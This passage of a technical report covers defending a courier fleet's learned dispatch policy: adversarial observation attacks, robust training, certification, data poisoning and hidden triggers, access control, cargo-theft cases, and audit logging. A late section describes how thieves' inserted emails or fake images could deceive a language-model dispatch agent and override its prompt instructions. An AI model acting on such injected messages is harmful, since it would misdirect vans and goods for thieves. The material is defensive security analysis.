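Errors can also build up, because each decision changes the situation in which the policy makes the next one. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to choose when to alter the observations of a simulated self-driving car turning left across traffic. In most cases, it caused a collision more than 90% of the time by altering no more than three observations. That rate probably doesn't carry over to dispatch, where the dispatcher can often correct a wrong choice by reassigning the job a minute later. Timing still matters, though. A false report that might change nothing on a quiet morning could leave a district short of vans for an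 hour if it arrives just before the evening peak, when the dispatcher is positioning empty ones.

### The robust objective

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned the caution of the two-van example into a training goal. Let s be the true state of the fleet. At each step, the attacker may show the policy any state from an allowed set B(s) instead. Training looks for the policy π with the best return against the worst such attacker:

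max over π, min over ν, of E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …], with ν(s) always in B(s).

Here ν is the attacker's rule for replacing states, and rₖ is the reward k steps ahead. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the vans continue from the true state s.

Some research uses "robust" for a different problem, in which the policy sees the true state but the world behaves differently from the training simulator. *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (2022) trained a policy for electric taxis to handle this problem. When the simulated city differed from the training model, the policy's costs for moving empty vehicles were 75.8% lower than those of methods without this training. The policy was not designed to handle false position reports from taxis.

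Two results from Zhang and colleagues show why the objective is hard to achieve. First, the best policy may have to act partly at random. In a three-state example, a policy that is perfect with true observations gets no reward once an attacker swaps them, while one that acts at random still gets some. Second, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, so designers have to decide which ones matter most.

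The paper also limits the possible damage. If an allowed false observation can change the policy's action probabilities by at most D (measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), the loss is at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R·D,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, the policy in effect plans about 100 steps ahead and can earn at most 100·R if rewards are never negative. The formula then gives about 19,800·R·D, which is more than the policy could ever earn unless D is below about 0.5%. With γ = 0.9, D only has to be below 5.5%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the planning horizon grows, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

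The company's checks determine how large B(s) has to be. Under the earlier assumptions, a speed limit alone lets a false position drift 3 kilometres in ten minutes, or 6 minutes of driving at 30 kilometres an hour. The odometry comparison limits an undetected drift to about 90 metres in an hour, which is 11 seconds of driving. A policy for a fleet that uses the odometry comparison can therefore be much less cautious.

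### Fake queues at a traffic light

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) shows how much the allowed set matters. The study simulates a junction in Cologne where, every 10 seconds, a learned controller uses reported queue lengths and waiting times to choose which lanes get a green light. The attacker can add invented vehicles to the two lanes of one approach, but cannot erase real vehicles or change reports from elsewhere.

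| Attacker | Average wait with 10 fake vehicles per lane | With 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Imitates the controller, seeing one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitates the controller, seeing the whole junction | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always adds as many vehicles as allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

In these tests, limiting what attackers could change reduced harm far more than limiting what they knew. The average wait was 5.3 seconds without an attack. The simplest deliberate attack did at least as much harm as the sophisticated ones, so keeping the policy secret would not have helped. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access to the controller raised the wait only to 17.0 seconds using 10 fake vehicles per lane, while an attacker who could alter every input in either direction raised it to 56.4 seconds.

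A selfish driver also has a motive for the attack. With 10 fake vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A courier customer could similarly gain by faking demand nearby so that the dispatcher keeps empty vans close.

Under every attack in the table, the learned controller produced a shorter average wait than the fixed timetable did with no attacker (38.9 seconds). These results therefore do not favour going back to a fixed timetable, but they cover only one junction, and a well-tuned timetable might do better. Saleh and colleagues suggest rejecting reported queues that grow faster than is physically possible, then testing that filter and a more robustly trained policy against attackers who adapt.

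### Training on false observations

Adversarial training includes false data in a policy's training to prepare the policy for it. When Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version, it ruined the policy. Their tests included Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The scores below are average rewards, and "strongest attack" means the most damaging of five attacks.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
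|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 |
| Attacks in half of the training steps | 174 | 42 |
| Penalty for changing actions | 3,704 | 1,224 |

The penalty in the last row grows with the largest change in the policy's behaviour that any observation in B(s) could cause. It trains the policy to act similarly in states that an attacker could make it confuse. In this case, it did not reduce normal performance, but the policy still lost two-thirds of its reward under attack.

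Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, got better results in a warehouse-style simulation of four robots on an 8-by-8 grid. The robots share one policy, and each sees only the cells around it. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. Under the strongest attack only 2.5% did, because one robot's wrong turn blocks the others.

Ahmed combined the behaviour penalty with attacks designed against a frozen copy of the original policy. In early trials, where the attacks kept adapting to the policy, its behaviour had become too rigid. Ahmed also kept the version that performed best under attack rather than the one with the best normal results. Success under the strongest attack rose to 59.2%, and success under normal conditions was 96.7%. Adding a term that rewards stable choices under random noise raised success under the strongest attack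 to 77.5%, with normal success at 95.0%. Averaged over 21 attack settings, though, the term raised success by only 2.4 percentage points.

The attack in this test is not very realistic. Each cell in a robot's view is 1 if it contains something and 0 if it doesn't, and the strongest attack shifted these values by at most 0.2, so rounding them back to 0 or 1 would undo it. Rounding would not correct a van's false report of its district, because that changes the dispatcher's counts by a whole vehicle.

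Physical tests have used robots that rely on cameras. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), attack patterns reduced a robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested a defence on a robot arm, with 100 trials for each task and condition. Printed patterns cut the average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%, and training against them on the same task raised it to 48.5%. Reusing defences learned on two other tasks gave 45.8%, which suggests that a company need not develop a completely new defence for every task. But these policies interpret images, while a dispatch policy mostly reads positions, times and counts.

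The courier company could apply the same idea in its own simulator. An attacking program would choose a few vans, and the simulator would give the policy false districts for them while leaving their positions in the simulated city unchanged. The company should then measure how much the extra caution lengthens jobs on an ordinary day. At 2 requests a minute, every half-minute added to the average job occupies one more van, and the fleet has only four spare vans.

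### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter a decision. One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which runs the policy on many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common choice. If that choice wins with probability p, no change smaller than

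R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all inputs.

In the earlier nearest-van example, A reports 4 minutes and B reports 7. With noise of σ = 2 minutes on each report, A is nearer in about 86% of the copies, so R = 2 × 1.06, or 2.1 minutes. With less noise, A is nearer in more of the copies but σ is smaller, so R is still 2.1. The guarantee is correct but doesn't help here, because A's report is wrong by 8 minutes.

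The certified size is useful as a warning. This choice can withstand an error of about 2 minutes, but A's unverified position could be off by 9 minutes. The dispatcher could ask for a scan whenever the possible error exceeds the certified size, and skip it when one van is far closer than all the others.

A certificate applies only to the exact system and type of attack it describes. Ahmed's certificates cover a smoothed version of the policy, so they don't apply to the unsmoothed policy the robots use. *CertVLA* (2026) certifies robot policies against visual attacks, but only if the visible corruption stays within a bounded part of the image.

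### Attackers who respond to the defence

Several defences have looked strong until someone tried a better attack. Zhang and colleagues report that a defence by Behzadan and Munir had raised a policy's score under attack in the video game Pong from −21, the lowest possible, to −5. When they tested a policy with that kind of training against a stronger attack, it scored −21. A company could also overestimate Zhang and colleagues' own method by testing it with only a standard attack. On the Hopper robot, one such attack reduced the policy's reward only from 3,704 to 3,698, but the strongest attack cut it to 1,224.

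An alternative is to train the attacker and the defence against each other. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) does this for a navigation service whose travel times an attacker can falsify. The method alternately trains a new attacker against the current mix of detectors and a new detector against the current mix of attackers, and stops when neither side can gain by changing strategy. Training penalises the detector for each false alarm, so it cannot succeed by raising the alarm all the time.

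On three simulated road networks, the resulting detector limited the extra travel time to 24–38% under the worst attack found. It outperformed a conventional anomaly detector by 4–34%. A worse attack may exist, because each training step only approximates the best response. The model also assumes that all false data stops as soon as the detector correctly raises an alarm. Even with that assumption, the remaining delay would be too much for the courier fleet, whose jobs can lengthen by only about 15%.

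Undetected false reports can harm a policy that plans ahead more than a simple one. If the planner of Francos and colleagues relies on a taxi that never collects anyone, its simulations become inaccurate, and it can make worse decisions than the simpler rule it was meant to improve. The attackers in this study know about the monitor that removes hostile taxis and keep their false positions close to the true ones, so the monitor also checks for missed pickups and jobs that are repeatedly reassigned. Reporting a position closer to the true one makes a hostile taxi harder to detect, but it also limits the jobs the taxi can attract.

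### When the training data is false

Training against false observations protects a policy while it is running. It does not help if someone corrupts what the policy learns from.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed observations | While the policy is running | A van reports a false position |
| Poisoned training data | Before training | Invented journeys make a street look slow |
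| Altered rewards | Before or during training | Accomplices confirm deliveries that never happened, so choosing a dishonest van looks like a success |
| Hidden trigger | Before training, then again later | An unusual pattern of bookings makes the policy leave a district empty |

If a company trains its dispatch policy on data that outsiders supply, an attacker can poison that data without breaking in. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) points out that any malicious or hacked user of a crowdsourced transport service can contribute false records. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an attack that targets one behaviour may need only a few well-chosen samples, while general disruption usually requires access to much more of the data.

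Suppose the courier company has 20 genuine records of journeys to one street, each about 6 minutes long. A driver who dislikes the street adds five false records of 30 minutes. The average rises to 10.8 minutes, and the policy learns to avoid sending vans there. The median, the middle value when the records are in order, stays at about 6 minutes until false records outnumber genuine ones. Using medians is therefore a simple defence against false travel times, although medians would also be slow to reflect a genuine new delay.

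Altered rewards can reinforce themselves. If a courier policy learned from completed jobs, as DiDi's GenMatch model does, a dishonest driver could use fake customers to build up a record of successful deliveries. The next version of the policy would then send that driver more work, which would produce more false successes. This would be harder to do if a delivery counted as successful only when an established customer or a trustworthy scan confirmed it.

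Hidden triggers are harder to find because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. Kalra (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted triggers in policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. This took only simple edits to the recordings, and the later attack needed no access to the policy's internal workings. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of surrounding vehicles as a trigger for simulated self-driving cars and tested poisoning rates of 10% to 40%. The poisoning hardly changed normal driving. More complicated triggers, involving more vehicles, needed more poisoned data. In the courier fleet, 10% of a day's records is 120 jobs, about what three vans produce.

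Before releasing a new version, the company can compare it with the old one on a fixed set of days whose data it trusts. This should expose poisoning that makes the policy generally worse, but probably not poisoning that takes effect only under conditions absent from those days. The company also can't avoid the problem by training only once. *RideSkill* (2026) notes that learned ride-sharing policies generally need retraining for each new fleet size or demand pattern. Each retraining is another chance for false records to get in.

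### Limits outside the policy

A small program between the policy and the vans can enforce hard limits regardless of what the policy has learned. It removes forbidden assignments and lets the policy choose from the rest, a technique called action masking. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) used it in simulated factories, where the learned scheduler outperformed twelve conventional rules despite random machine breakdowns. A learned policy can therefore remain competitive with masking, though the study did not test masking against attackers.

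The simplest limit for a delivery fleet is a maximum number of vehicles per street, such as the five vans that the courier dispatcher first sends to a burst of bookings. But an attacker who spreads false bookings over six streets could tie up all 30 courier vans. The company also needs a fleet-wide limit, such as four vans at a time for bookings from unverified customers. Fake bookings from new accounts could then tie up only the four spare vans, and the other 26 could still handle 120 ordinary requests an hour from established customers.

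Four vans at 13 minutes a job can serve about 18 unverified bookings an hour. If more genuine new customers than that book, some will wait while other vans stand idle, so the company could relax the limit in quiet hours. Five fake bookings can also use up the limit for a street and block everyone else there. Exempting established customers from the street limit would avoid most of that harm.

The program must base its limits on data that the attacker does not control. If it counts the vans on a street by their reported positions, a false position can hide a van from the count. The dispatcher's record of the orders it has issued is a better source, as long as nobody can alter the record or the limits.

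Another limit can stop vans that send false data, and it doesn't rely on their positions. If the program suspends any van after two failed pickups in a row, six vans sending false data block 12 requests in total, instead of the 18 an hour estimated earlier. The rule will also suspend some vans that send true data. If 5% of their pickups fail independently, two failures in a row will happen about three times in a day of 1,200 jobs. A call from a human dispatcher could return most of those vans to service within minutes.

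## Controlling who can read, change and issue dispatch rules

The limit of four vans for unverified bookings protects the courier fleet only if unauthorised people can't raise it. Someone at the company has to be able to raise it when business grows, and someone has to be able to redirect a van when a driver falls ill. A single login often allows both and also shows the live map, so anyone who steals it can track the vans, redirect them and raise the limit.

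### What each power is worth to an intruder

An intruder with read-only access learns which vans carry valuable loads and where they will be. According to Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft*, thieves who break into a transport company's records look up when and where such loads will move, then pose as a legitimate carrier and offer a low rate. Read access also makes other attacks easier, including the one with 15 spoofing devices.

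Someone who is allowed to assign orders can steal without changing the dispatch rule. *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2025) describes a fraud against DoorDash in 2020 and 2021. A delivery driver and his accomplices placed expensive orders through customer accounts. They used an employee's login to reassign the orders by hand to driver accounts they controlled, then reported them as delivered and collected the pay. Afterwards they changed the status from "delivered" back to "in process" so they could reassign the same orders again. Each round usually took less than five minutes, and they repeated it hundreds of times for many of the orders, taking more than $2.5 million. The employee was part of the scheme and also pleaded guilty, according to Insurance Journal's *California DoorDash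 Driver Pleads Guilty to Stealing $2.5M in Deliveries Scam* (2025).

Changing a rule affects every job that follows. Suppose an intruder edits the courier company's rule so that the average job takes 16 minutes instead of 13. Thirty vans can then serve only 1.875 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 75 requests over a ten-hour day. The edit wastes 360 van-minutes an hour. An intruder who could only issue orders would need to send 36 bad ones an hour, each wasting ten minutes, to do as much harm, and drivers would soon start phoning in about them.

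### How thieves take over freight accounts

Much of the public evidence on such break-ins comes from American trucking. Brokers there find carriers for companies with goods to ship, often through online freight marketplaces called load boards. In November 2025, the security company Proofpoint reported nearly two dozen email campaigns against trucking and logistics companies in about two months. The campaigns ranged from fewer than 10 messages to more than 1,000.

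Proofpoint's *Remote access, real cargo* describes how the attackers usually proceed. They take over a broker's load board account, advertise a load that does not exist, and send a link to carriers that reply. The link installs a remote-access tool of the kind technicians use to repair computers from elsewhere. Antivirus programs may let it through because it is legitimate software. The attackers then collect passwords and bid on real loads in the carrier's name. Proofpoint has high confidence that they work with organised crime groups. Its figures are for the number of campaigns, not the number of loads stolen.

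Proofpoint also relays one company's account from a public Reddit post. The intruder deleted existing bookings, blocked notifications to the human dispatcher, added a device to the dispatcher's phone extension, booked loads in the company's name and arranged their transport. The account is unconfirmed, though the link it mentions closely resembles one Proofpoint had seen the attackers use in July. Blocking the notifications mattered as much as making the bookings because it delayed discovery.

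The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) reports that the thieves then change the carrier's contact details in the federal register of trucking companies and update its insurance so that it can accept loads it previously could not. They pass the job to another driver, who may not know about the theft, and provide altered papers and a new destination. Accomplices then move the goods to their own truck. The carrier may suspect nothing until brokers ask about missing loads.

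Estimates of cargo theft losses differ ninefold. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) counts 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada, while The Record's *Cargo-thieving hackers running sophisticated campaigns* cites an estimate of $6.6 billion from the fleet management company Geotab. Experts quoted by Truck News think many companies keep quiet about thefts to protect their reputations and insurance premiums, which may explain part of the gap.

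All of these attacks targeted accounts and people rather than learned policies. The thieves could log in and book the load, so they did not need to mislead a neural network. The cases are strong evidence for controlling access, but they don't show how often anyone tampers with a dispatch model.

### The thefts of data-centre equipment in 2026

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Their methods include hijacking broker and carrier accounts, using false identity papers and, in a few cases, ramming the escort car.

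The firmest facts about these cargo thefts come from police. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that investigators near Chicago found two trailers in June with $300,000 of copper wire and about $1 million of data-centre equipment, reported stolen in Alabama and Florida. In a Nevada case from July 2025, a truckload of semiconductors and Apple products worth about $15 million disappeared, and police found the empty trailer in California two weeks later. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes a California recovery of more than $2.2 million in goods, including $550,000 of server switches made for Meta.

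The most dramatic cases rest on thinner evidence. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, which also draws on NBC, describes the theft of a $13 million load bound for Georgia and a $10 million load bound for Texas. In each case a vehicle struck the escort, and the truck drove on and vanished. WIRED reported two similar attacks on trucks heading for Southern California, so it is unclear whether these are the same thefts. Both news organisations relied on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles detective who now investigates cargo theft privately. TechSpot notes that WIRED could not independently verify the attacks because Pachuca withheld details that would identify them. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that two people in freight security had heard of such attacks, but five law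 enforcement agencies did not confirm them.

Investigators believe the drivers were involved and suspect that much of the equipment goes abroad, some of it to China, but neither claim has been established for the individual loads.

The false tracking data is also an inference. Investigators found that someone had apparently spoofed the coordinates of the Texas load, which a tracking app was monitoring. They could have used counterfeit satellite signals, but a modified phone or a stolen app account could send false coordinates with much less effort. The method matters for defence because an antenna array detects counterfeit signals but not false messages from a phone. Investigators of a $1 million tequila theft also say the thieves faked location data, according to Transport Topics' *Guy Fieri's Tequila Stolen in Double Brokering Scheme*. In a lobster theft described in The Loadstar's *New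 report reveals hidden extra costs of cargo crime*, the thieves switched the tracking off instead.

Some industry figures need more caution. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* reports that more than $150 million of AI equipment has been stolen this year and that deception played a part in 92% of thefts of high-value technology. It credits CargoNet, Verisk's cargo theft business, but the figures appear to come from Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring. The article also says that losses above $30 million now occur weekly. At that rate, losses would pass $150 million in five weeks and reach at least $390 million in a quarter, whereas Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports $304.6 million for cargo of every kind.

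Verisk's own counts suggest a slower shift towards deception. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, incidents classed as theft fell from 488 to 378, while fictitious pickups, in which someone collects a load under false pretences, fell only from 165 to 158. The share of all incidents that were fictitious pickups therefore rose from about 18% to 23%.

### Roles for the courier company

Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs instead of individuals. As NIST defines it, each user has one or more roles, and each role has one or more privileges. A person may perform an action only if at least one of their roles permits it. When a human dispatcher becomes a rule author, the company changes one role assignment, which updates all of that person's permissions.

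| Role | May read | May change | May order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Own jobs and a plain description of the rule | Own availability | Nothing |
| Human dispatcher | Live map, open jobs, current rule | Nothing, but may restore an approved earlier version | Reassignments; new destinations only after confirmation |
| Rule author | Rules, test results, past jobs without customer names | Drafts | Nothing |
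| Approver | Drafts and test results | Nothing, but may release or reject a draft | Nothing |
| Model engineer | Training data without customer names | Candidate policies | Nothing |
| Outside carrier | Jobs it has accepted | Own contact details, after confirmation | Nothing |
| Software agent | Jobs it needs for its present task | Nothing | A limited number of reassignments per hour |

The table follows the principle of least privilege. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a NIST bulletin from 1995, divides it into three steps: identify what the person's job involves, determine the smallest set of privileges that job requires, and allow nothing else. An outside carrier that takes five parcels a day then sees five addresses instead of 1,200. According to the bulletin, tailoring access this closely is often difficult or costly in systems with less precise controls, so people end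 up with more access than they need. The principle is hardest to apply to the human dispatcher, who needs to see almost everything to rescue a late delivery at short notice, which makes the dispatcher's login the most valuable one to steal.

Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. The company makes rule author and approver mutually exclusive roles, so the software refuses to give both to the same user. In a 1997 paper listed by NIST, Kuhn works out the exact conditions under which such exclusions are safe. A third role can defeat the exclusion if, for example, it lets a server administrator edit files on the live dispatcher, because that person can then write and install a rule without being an author or approver. An administrator who assigns roles could also create a second account and use it to approve the first account's work, so role changes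 need two people as well.

A firm with 30 vans may not have enough managers to fully separate drafting rules from approving them. A weaker control lets one manager do both but stops anyone from approving their own draft. Model engineers need the same restriction, since a new policy changes assignments at least as much as a new rule does.

The same principle applies to single orders. At DoorDash, one login could both reassign an order and reopen it after delivery. If the courier company required a second person to reopen delivered jobs, and 1% of its 1,200 daily jobs needed reopening for legitimate reasons, that person would handle 12 such requests a day. Paying only once for each job would also prevent anyone from collecting a second payment by reopening it, and would take no staff time.

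### Logging in after a phishing email

Roles don't stop an attacker who can log in as the human dispatcher. A password with a code sent by text message is weak protection, because a fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site within seconds. A passkey avoids this because the user's phone or security key creates a pair of keys tied to the dispatch system's web address and keeps the private one.

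1. The dispatch system sends a random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that is asking.
3. The device signs both with the private key for that address.
4. The dispatch system checks the signature with the public key.

A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key to use there. According to Biometric Update's *Navigating the crossroads of identity*, this link between credential and website is why such keys resist phishing, unlike text-message codes.

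NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define levels of assurance for logging in. The highest requires two separate factors and a phishing-resistant method whose key cannot leave the device. The guidelines also describe step-up authentication, in which a user logged in at a lower level authenticates at a higher one when a task requires it. A human dispatcher could use an ordinary login for routine work and a security key only to change a destination or restore an old rule.

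Even a passkey does not help much once an intruder controls the computer, because the intruder can wait for the dispatcher to log in and use the open session. Proofpoint therefore recommends blocking any remote-access tool that the company's own administrators have not approved. Cleaning up after a break-in is harder, because the intruder may have installed several of these tools. In February 2026, Proofpoint's researchers deliberately let the cargo thieves into a decoy network. Proofpoint's *Beyond the breach* reports that the intruder stayed for more than a month and installed six remote-access tools.

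Thieves can also bypass the login by deceiving customer support. An indictment quoted in 404 Media's *Men Stole Over $1 Million from DoorDash Delivery Drivers* accuses two men of taking over drivers' accounts by impersonating the drivers to DoorDash's support staff. Replacing a lost passkey is therefore as sensitive as issuing the first one. The courier company can replace passkeys at the depot, where somebody knows the driver by sight.

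### Confirming a changed destination

Verisk (2026) warns that criminals who change the delivery address or contact after pickup bypass checks that cover only the choice of carrier. The FBI recommends verifying shipments through more than one channel, and Verisk's *Memorial Day cargo theft hit five-year high in 2025* specifies channels that the parties had established before the change.

The freight cases show why that detail matters, because the phone number in the email may belong to the thief, and so may the number in the federal register. Even a call to the right number can reach the wrong person if the intruder has added a device to the extension. The courier company should store a contact number when a customer opens an account, and accept a new number only after confirming it through the old one. If the company suspects that its own phone system has been compromised, staff can call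 from a mobile phone not connected to it.

If 2% of jobs change destination after pickup, confirming each change takes 24 calls a day. If each call takes three minutes and the van waits, the fleet loses 72 of its 2,400 spare van-minutes in a ten-hour day. The company therefore has time to confirm every change, at least on an average day. At peak times, it might let drivers continue their other stops and keep the parcel aboard until the customer answers.

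### Signing, testing and withdrawing a rule

Digital signatures let the dispatcher detect whether someone has altered a rule after its approval. The rule's author puts the rule, the policy's numerical weights, the limits and a version number into one package, which the author and the approver each sign with their own key. The dispatcher loads the package only if both signatures are valid and the version is newer than the one in use. Changing even one weight after signing makes both signatures invalid.

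The dispatcher must check who signed each rule, as well as whether the signature is valid. In Proofpoint's decoy network, the intruder sent remote-access software to an outside signing service, which returned it with a valid signature from a fraudulently used certificate, and Windows trusted it. The intruder also replaced older components whose certificates were no longer valid. An ordinary computer has to trust software from thousands of publishers, but a dispatch server can refuse every rule that is not signed with the keys of two named employees.

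A signature proves who approved a policy, but not that the policy is good. Two honest people can sign a bad policy if false delivery records have corrupted its training data. A staged release limits the damage. The new version first runs in the background, making assignments that no van receives, while staff compare them with the real ones. It then takes over dispatch every other hour. Testing it on three vans instead would give misleading results, because the two versions would compete for the same requests and affect each other's performance.

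The company can calculate how long the live stage has to last. If individual job times have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and each version handles n jobs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

6 · √(2/n) minutes.

Detecting a slowdown of 1 minute at three standard errors requires n = 648, or 1,296 jobs across the two versions, which takes about 11 hours. Detecting a slowdown of half a minute takes four times as long, a little over four working days. These are minimum times, because jobs in the same hour share the same traffic and so are not independent. The trial can run this long because an average of 14 minutes per job occupies 28 vans and leaves two spare. Like the fixed test days, the trial may miss a hidden trigger if nothing sets it off.

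Rollback to an earlier approved version should be quick, so the human dispatcher can order it without waiting for an approver. But an intruder could also use rollback to restore a version with a known weakness. The company therefore keeps a short signed list of versions that the dispatcher may restore, and removes any that it has withdrawn for security reasons. Every release and rollback needs an entry in the audit log.

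### Should the rules be secret?

Attack models, including those of Yang and colleagues and of Lei and Ukkusuri, often assume that the attacker knows at least roughly how the rule works. It would be unwise to dismiss their results just because the rule is confidential, since people can infer a good deal from outcomes, as Wang and colleagues did with Waze's displayed speeds.

Drivers could also work out a courier rule quickly. Suppose the dispatcher adds a secret penalty of between 0 and 16 minutes to the apparent pickup time of any van with a low trust score. To find the penalty, a driver with a low score and a trusted driver have an accomplice book a collection when the low-trust van is 8 minutes closer than the trusted one. The penalty is below 8 minutes if the low-trust van gets the job and above 8 if the trusted van does. Each booking halves the range, so five bookings fix the penalty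 to within half a minute, at a cost of $25 in deposits. Other vans would take some of the jobs, so the drivers would need a few more bookings.

Knowing the dispatch rule may not help an attacker much, since the crudest deliberate attack in Saleh and colleagues' traffic-light study did at least as much harm as the sophisticated ones.

Drivers have good reason to see the dispatch rule because it determines what they earn. Taxi drivers who know how the queue should work can notice if others have paid to jump it, as some did at JFK airport. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work also requires digital labour platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated systems that make decisions about them. A regulator would need more than a description to find out whether a dispatcher neglects a poor district. It would need the exact version of the rule in force and a record of the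 dispatcher's decisions, but not the live positions of vans.

The courier company should keep its inputs secret: live positions, the value of loads, customers' addresses and all keys. The case for hiding alarm thresholds is less clear. Secrecy has some value there, because someone who knows that the neighbourhood alarm goes off at five bookings in ten minutes will make only four. But the company should rely mainly on defences that work just as well when everyone knows about them, such as the fleet-wide limit of four vans for unverified customers.

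### Insiders, suppliers and software agents

A passkey does not stop an employee who is entitled to log in. David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, told Rogelberg that organised groups have infiltrated supply chains among both drivers and warehouse operators. Overhaul has a commercial interest in saying this, but the DoorDash employee's guilty plea shows that such insiders exist. Narrow permissions and second approvals limit what a single insider can do. The company can also tell a driver that a parcel is fragile without disclosing that it is worth $50,000.

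Outside carriers present a different problem, because thieves can buy a carrier that has a good record. Verisk describes criminals who acquired established carriers, used their records to book loads, and never delivered them. Such schemes declined in the second quarter of 2026, but the two truck thefts that WIRED investigated both involved carrier registration numbers that had recently changed hands, according to Tom's Hardware. A courier company should therefore suspend a carrier's role when its owner, bank account or contact details change, and check it again from the start. It cannot leave these checks entirely to a vetting service, because Verisk warned in September 2026 of stolen logins for the compliance platforms that brokers trust.

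The supplier of the dispatch software may ask for permanent remote access to fix faults. That would give anyone who breaks into the supplier a way into every customer's fleet. The courier company can instead grant access for a single repair, have it expire after a few hours, and keep the release keys to itself. The supplier then delivers a corrected version that goes through the same signatures and trials as any other.

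Software agents are the latest to be given dispatch permissions. An agent typically uses a language model to read messages and operate other programs, for example to rebook a parcel when a customer writes to say nobody will be home. The methods the freight thieves used to deceive people could also deceive agents. Proofpoint saw thieves insert messages into genuine email conversations, where an agent might mistake a thief's new address for the customer's instruction. Keith Lewis of Verisk CargoNet told Truck News that he constantly sees AI-generated pictures of broken-down trucks, which thieves send to explain a delay. An agent that accepted such a picture as proof could hand the load to a fictitious replacement.

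Each agent needs its own identity and key. If it uses a human dispatcher's login, it gets permissions it doesn't need, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two gave an order. It also needs a limit on how fast it can reassign vans, since it could reassign all 30 in seconds. If the courier company allows ten reassignments an hour and each wrong one wastes ten van-minutes, the worst hour uses 100 of the 240 spare van-minutes, and the fleet keeps up. The dispatch software must enforce this limit, because a later message may override an instruction in the agent's prompt.

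An agent may propose a new destination, but a person should confirm it through the second channel. Confirmation by another agent adds little if both run on the same model, because a message that deceived the first may well deceive the other. For the same reason, a person should approve any dispatch rules that an agent drafts.

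## Recording decisions, falling back safely and recovering

Approvals and limits will not stop every bad order. When a van goes to the wrong street, the company has to find out whether the cause was a false position, a changed rule or a person's instruction, and keep delivering while it investigates.

### What the log must hold for one assignment

In the earlier example, a false position made van 21 seem one minute from a pharmacy when it was 15 minutes away. An investigator reconstructing that assignment would need these entries in the audit log.

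| Entry | Van 21 and the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Every van's position report with its tag, and the pharmacy's request |
| Inputs as used | The positions after any correction, and a list of those rejected |
| Check results | Van 21: tag valid, speed check passed, odometry comparison unavailable |
| Versions | The signed policy, rules, limits and travel times in force |
| Scores | Van 21: 1 minute. Van 7: 3 minutes. Van 12: 9 minutes |
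| Order sent | Van 21 to the pharmacy, with the time |
| Human override | None |
| Outcome | Driver scans the parcel 15 minutes later |

The chosen van's score was 1 minute but the pickup came after 15, which reveals the error. No check caught it, probably because the odometry comparison was missing. The log also needs the scores of the vans that weren't chosen, because they show that van 7 was the better choice. If the policy chooses partly at random, the log must also keep the random numbers, or a replay could produce a different order.

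*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar record for software agents. Each entry has separate fields for the proposed action, the checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. It also identifies the data and code behind the action, and any other agent that delegated the task. The record leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and versions. In a test on synthetic data, searching the fields for guardrail decisions returned only correct results, while just 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were correct.

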